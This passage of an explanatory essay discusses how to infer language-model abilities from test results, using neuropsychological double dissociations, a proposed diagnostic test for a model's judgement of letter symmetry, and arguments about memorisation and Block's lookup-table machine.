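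The other cause is interference between methods. The small model that learned modular addition had a general method, but its answers to new sums were unreliable at first because the sums it had memorised still interfered.

Unequal conditions can also make people look better than they are. In one study, people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in complicated sentences. But the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

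The second form of bias, which Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism, is dismissing a model's success because it used a non-human method. A person who works out 38 + 47 by adding 40 and 47 and taking away 2 can add, even though most people learn to carry the one. They argue that a method should be judged by whether it works in general. If the best models identified McCarty and Morales's imagined figures by reasoning about descriptions, we could reasonably conclude that they solve the task differently from most people, but not that they can't really solve it.

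People may also overestimate human performance. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other creatures and machines against an inflated idea of human ability. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) asks whether it is fair to dismiss people's errors as slips while counting a model's errors against it. The experiments on potemkin understanding are open to this objection because they didn't give the same tests to a human group.

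### When an excuse is legitimate

The claim that a model is competent can't be tested if no failure could count against it. Someone determined to defend a model can always find another explanation for its failures. If it gets the folded H wrong, they can say the wording may have been unclear. If it still fails with better wording, they can say it may have needed more time, an example, or a different format.

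*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) argues that anyone who blames a failure on the test conditions needs independent evidence. It adds that researchers rarely provide such evidence, even when they study people. The best evidence is a successful prediction that removing the proposed obstacle will restore performance.

Researchers disagree about what models' failures on one test of analogies show. If ABC becomes ABE, then MNO should become MNQ, because the last letter moves forward two places. In a shuffled alphabet that begins T, H, K, B, R, THK should become THR. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell found that models did worse with shuffled alphabets, and concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the models had trouble counting places in an unfamiliar order. People also have to keep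 track of places, but they can look back at the printed alphabet.

If Webb and colleagues are right, a model that fails these analogies should solve them when it can run a program to do the counting. Without the program, it should also have trouble saying which letter comes two places after K, but it should do well on shuffled problems that don't involve counting. If it can count the places correctly but still fails the analogy, counting isn't the obstacle.

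Removing an obstacle can show that a model has an ability only if the change doesn't also do the task for it. GPT-5.2 compared stacks of cubes almost perfectly after a program turned them to a standard view, but the program had done the rotation. Extra training raises a similar problem. Many image networks recognise things by texture, so they label a cat with elephant skin "elephant". Robert Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on images where texture didn't help, and those networks relied on shape. Firestone infers that the earlier networks could have used shape but had never needed to. The result shows that such a network can learn to use shape, but not that a network without the new training already had the ability.

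If removing the obstacle doesn't help, the claim of competence becomes less plausible. Another obstacle may still be responsible, but anyone who defends the claim now has to name one and test it.

### How neuropsychologists reason from deficits

Neuropsychologists also try to infer from failures how a system is organised. After surgery on both sides of the brain, a patient known as HM could no longer commit new events to long-term memory. But his short-term memory was intact, and he could repeat a list of six digits. This is a single dissociation, since one ability suffered and another didn't. It fitted the leading theory of the 1960s, which held that information reaches long-term memory through short-term memory.

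Another patient, KF, had the opposite problem after a head injury. Given two digits, he could recall only the first, but he could still learn new material normally. According to the leading theory, this should have been impossible. The cases of HM and KF form a double dissociation, which suggests that information can reach long-term memory without relying on the short-term memory used for repeating digits.

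Single dissociations are often less informative, because one task may simply be harder. A patient who can read common words but not rare ones probably doesn't have a separate system for each. Double dissociations avoid this problem only if researchers define them carefully, as Davies (2010), in *Double Dissociation*, explains using work by Tim Shallice. Suppose one system performs two tasks. Task 1 survives mild damage but collapses when the damage is severe, while task 2 gets steadily worse as damage increases. Two patients might then score as follows:

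| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Patient A, mild damage** | 95% | 70% |
| **Patient B, severe damage** | 10% | 20% |

For a double dissociation to rule out damage to a single system, patient A must do better than patient B on task 1, and B must do better than A on task 2. It isn't enough that A does better on task 1 than on task 2 and B does the reverse, because B could still be worse than A on both tasks. In that case, different amounts of damage to a single system can explain all four scores.

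Two tasks may share almost everything even when each can fail without the other. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, imagines one person who is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and another who is allergic to peanuts but can eat prawns. People don't have separate digestive systems for the two foods. Backup methods can also mislead researchers by making tasks look more separate than they are. Picking fruit and writing on a blackboard both normally use the legs and the right hand. But someone with an injured right hand can pick fruit with the left and can't write well, while someone with injured legs can write sitting down but can't reach the fruit.

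Davies therefore treats a double dissociation as evidence for the best available explanation, not as proof of separate parts. Chater points out that a single dissociation can also be strong evidence if a whole class of theories can't account for it. KF's case, for example, contradicted the leading theory even without HM's case.

### Patients and models

Doctors can often find out what a patient could do before an injury, and they can compare the patient with healthy people. *Wanted* (Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray, 2003) defines deficits and dissociations by comparing a patient with a control group. A model that can't fold an H usually hasn't lost an ability, because it may never have had it. We can call its failure a deficit only by comparing it with people, other models or its own performance on other tasks, and these comparisons may give different answers. A model that judges 60% of folds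 correctly has a deficit compared with people who score 95%, but not compared with models that score 50%.

Neuropsychologists also assume that healthy minds are organised in the same way, which lets them combine evidence from HM and KF. Two language models may have different designs and training data, so we can't make the same assumption about them. Claude 1 did better than GPT-3.5 on Lee and Lim's H-Test and worse on their Letter Geometry questions, which is the pattern a proper double dissociation requires. But the difference on Letter Geometry is only three or four questions out of about 90, which could easily be chance. Even a large difference wouldn't show that both models have separate systems for the two tests, because the two models may be organised differently.

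Another assumption is that damage removes something without reorganising the rest. This is a reasonable starting point for brain injuries, but further training can change a model throughout, and some ablations disrupt far more than their target.

Ablation solves the problem of the missing normal state, because researchers can test the same model before and after ablating it. They can also ablate identical copies of a model in different ways. For this purpose, models are better subjects than patients. But most reports of what models can't do involve undamaged models.

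### Diagnosing the folded H

The same reasoning can narrow down why a model fails to fold an H. Suppose a model describes the letter correctly, but when it has to answer in one word, it denies that the letter is symmetric about its crossbar. There are at least five possible causes:

- **No shape information.** The model can repeat a familiar description of an H, but nothing in its hidden states carries enough detail about the shape, such as the height of the bar.
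- **Spelling hidden by tokens.** The model doesn't work out which letters it has to fold. This can't explain a failure on H alone, which is usually a token by itself, but it could on a word such as HIDE. Every letter in HIDE folds onto itself from top to bottom, while HIRE fails because of the R.
- **Information unused.** A hidden state carries the shape, but the answer doesn't depend on it.
- **No folding procedure.** The model has the shape but no method for working out where the ink lands.
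- **Question misread.** The model folds along the wrong line, or takes "symmetric" to mean something else.

A researcher could change the test in four ways. The prompt could give the strokes as coordinates and keep the same question. The model could write out its reasoning. The question could avoid the word "symmetric" and ask whether every mark below the crease lands on a mark above it. Or the prompt could show the top half next to the folded bottom half and ask whether this makes the letter symmetric. The table shows what should happen if the failure has only one cause.

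| Cause | Coordinates given | Reasoning allowed | Wording changed | Folded shape shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shape information | better | no better | no better | better |
| Spelling hidden by tokens | better | better if it spells out the word | no better | better |
| Information unused | possibly better | better | possibly better | better |
| No folding procedure | no better | no better | no better | better |
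| Question misread | no better | usually no better | better | depends on the misreading |

The second column distinguishes information the model lacks from information it has but doesn't use. Written reasoning can bring out something the model already has, such as the height of the bar, so that later steps can use it, but it can't supply a fact that the model lacks and can't work out. Giving the model coordinates shows whether it lacks information or a procedure, because exact measurements won't help someone who can't fold a shape.

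The last column is the least informative because showing the result removes most of the work, whatever caused the failure. It is mainly useful as a check on the rest of the test. A model that still fails may be unable to compare two shapes or may still misinterpret the question. Showing the folded shape should help a model that confused the direction of the fold, but it probably won't help one that treats any balanced-looking letter as symmetric.

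Identifying some causes of failure requires a further test. For example, writing HIDE as separate letters should help a model that has trouble with tokens but not one that lacks information about shape. If a model misread the question, its reasoning may show a correct solution to a different problem.

In a plain typeface, only nine capitals fold onto themselves from top to bottom: B, C, D, E, H, I, K, O and X. A model that always answered "no" would score 17 out of 26, or 65%, on the full alphabet, so a fair test would use nine letters that fold this way and nine that don't. The coordinates should sometimes describe an H with a raised bar, which doesn't fold onto itself. A model that still answers "yes" has probably recognised the letter and ignored the coordinates.

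A failure can also have two causes. If a model lacks information about the height of the bar and also misreads the question, neither adding coordinates nor rewording the question will help alone, so the researcher would have to try the changes in combination. Four changes, each present or absent, give 16 versions of the test, or 288 questions for 18 letters.

The exchange that Lee and Lim published used only one version and one letter. It is consistent with every row of the table except the one about tokens. The model's remark that the uprights would overlap suggests a misreading, but testing this would require a second version.

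### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Interpreting a success requires similar assumptions. A correct answer is good evidence of a representation only if the task needs that representation, nothing else produced the answer, and the success is stable.

Memory is the most obvious alternative explanation for a model's success on a test. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that GPT-4's training data included solutions to problems from a programming contest, and that it did much worse on problems missing from that data. They also describe a dispute about GPT-3, which seemed to match nine-year-olds on stories about people with false beliefs. When Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories without changing the reasoning they required, models did significantly worse.

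Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2025), in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition*, reply that critics often blame memorisation without showing how much a model relies on it, and that people also use memory on reasoning tests. This is fair, so the claim that a model memorised an answer has to meet the same standard as an excuse for failure. Someone who thinks a model has memorised the symmetry of H should predict that it will do worse on invented letters, and test that prediction. Yetman gives a simple example of such a test: asking a system that has a multiplication table up to 12 × 12 for 13 × 12.

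A system can also use a shortcut that works on most of the questions it gets. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a short program that imitated a psychiatrist. It looked for words such as "father" and replied with a stock question. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it in private. But people who set out to test it were rarely fooled for long.

Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that a system could pass every behavioural test without being intelligent, because intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour. The first part of *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes his example, a machine whose programmers have stored a good answer to anything a judge might ask. Its conversation could be as sensible as an intelligent adult's, but the machine only looks up its answers.

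No one could build this machine. With a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10⁶⁰ possible messages of 20 words. Even if only one in a trillion made sense, the table would need 10⁴⁸ entries for a single exchange. But a model could easily contain a smaller table for common questions, including most of the ones people ask about capital letters.

Block's argument makes a system's internal workings matter, but it doesn't support mechanistic chauvinism. Block also imagines Martians who behave just as we do, although their minds work very differently, and calls it "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. He can count the Martians as intelligent and not the machine because only the Martians can work out new answers. Millière and Rathkopf make the same distinction for arithmetic. They count a general method as competence at addition, even if no person would use it, but not a stored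 list of sums.

A model may have both a stored list of answers and a general method, so a researcher should test familiar and new letters separately. Suppose the model judges 95% of folds correctly for ordinary capitals but 55% for invented letters of similar complexity, when guessing would give 50%. Most of its success with capitals then probably comes from stored answers. If it instead scores 90% on the invented letters, it has a method that works beyond the alphabet, though that method may not involve anything like a picture.
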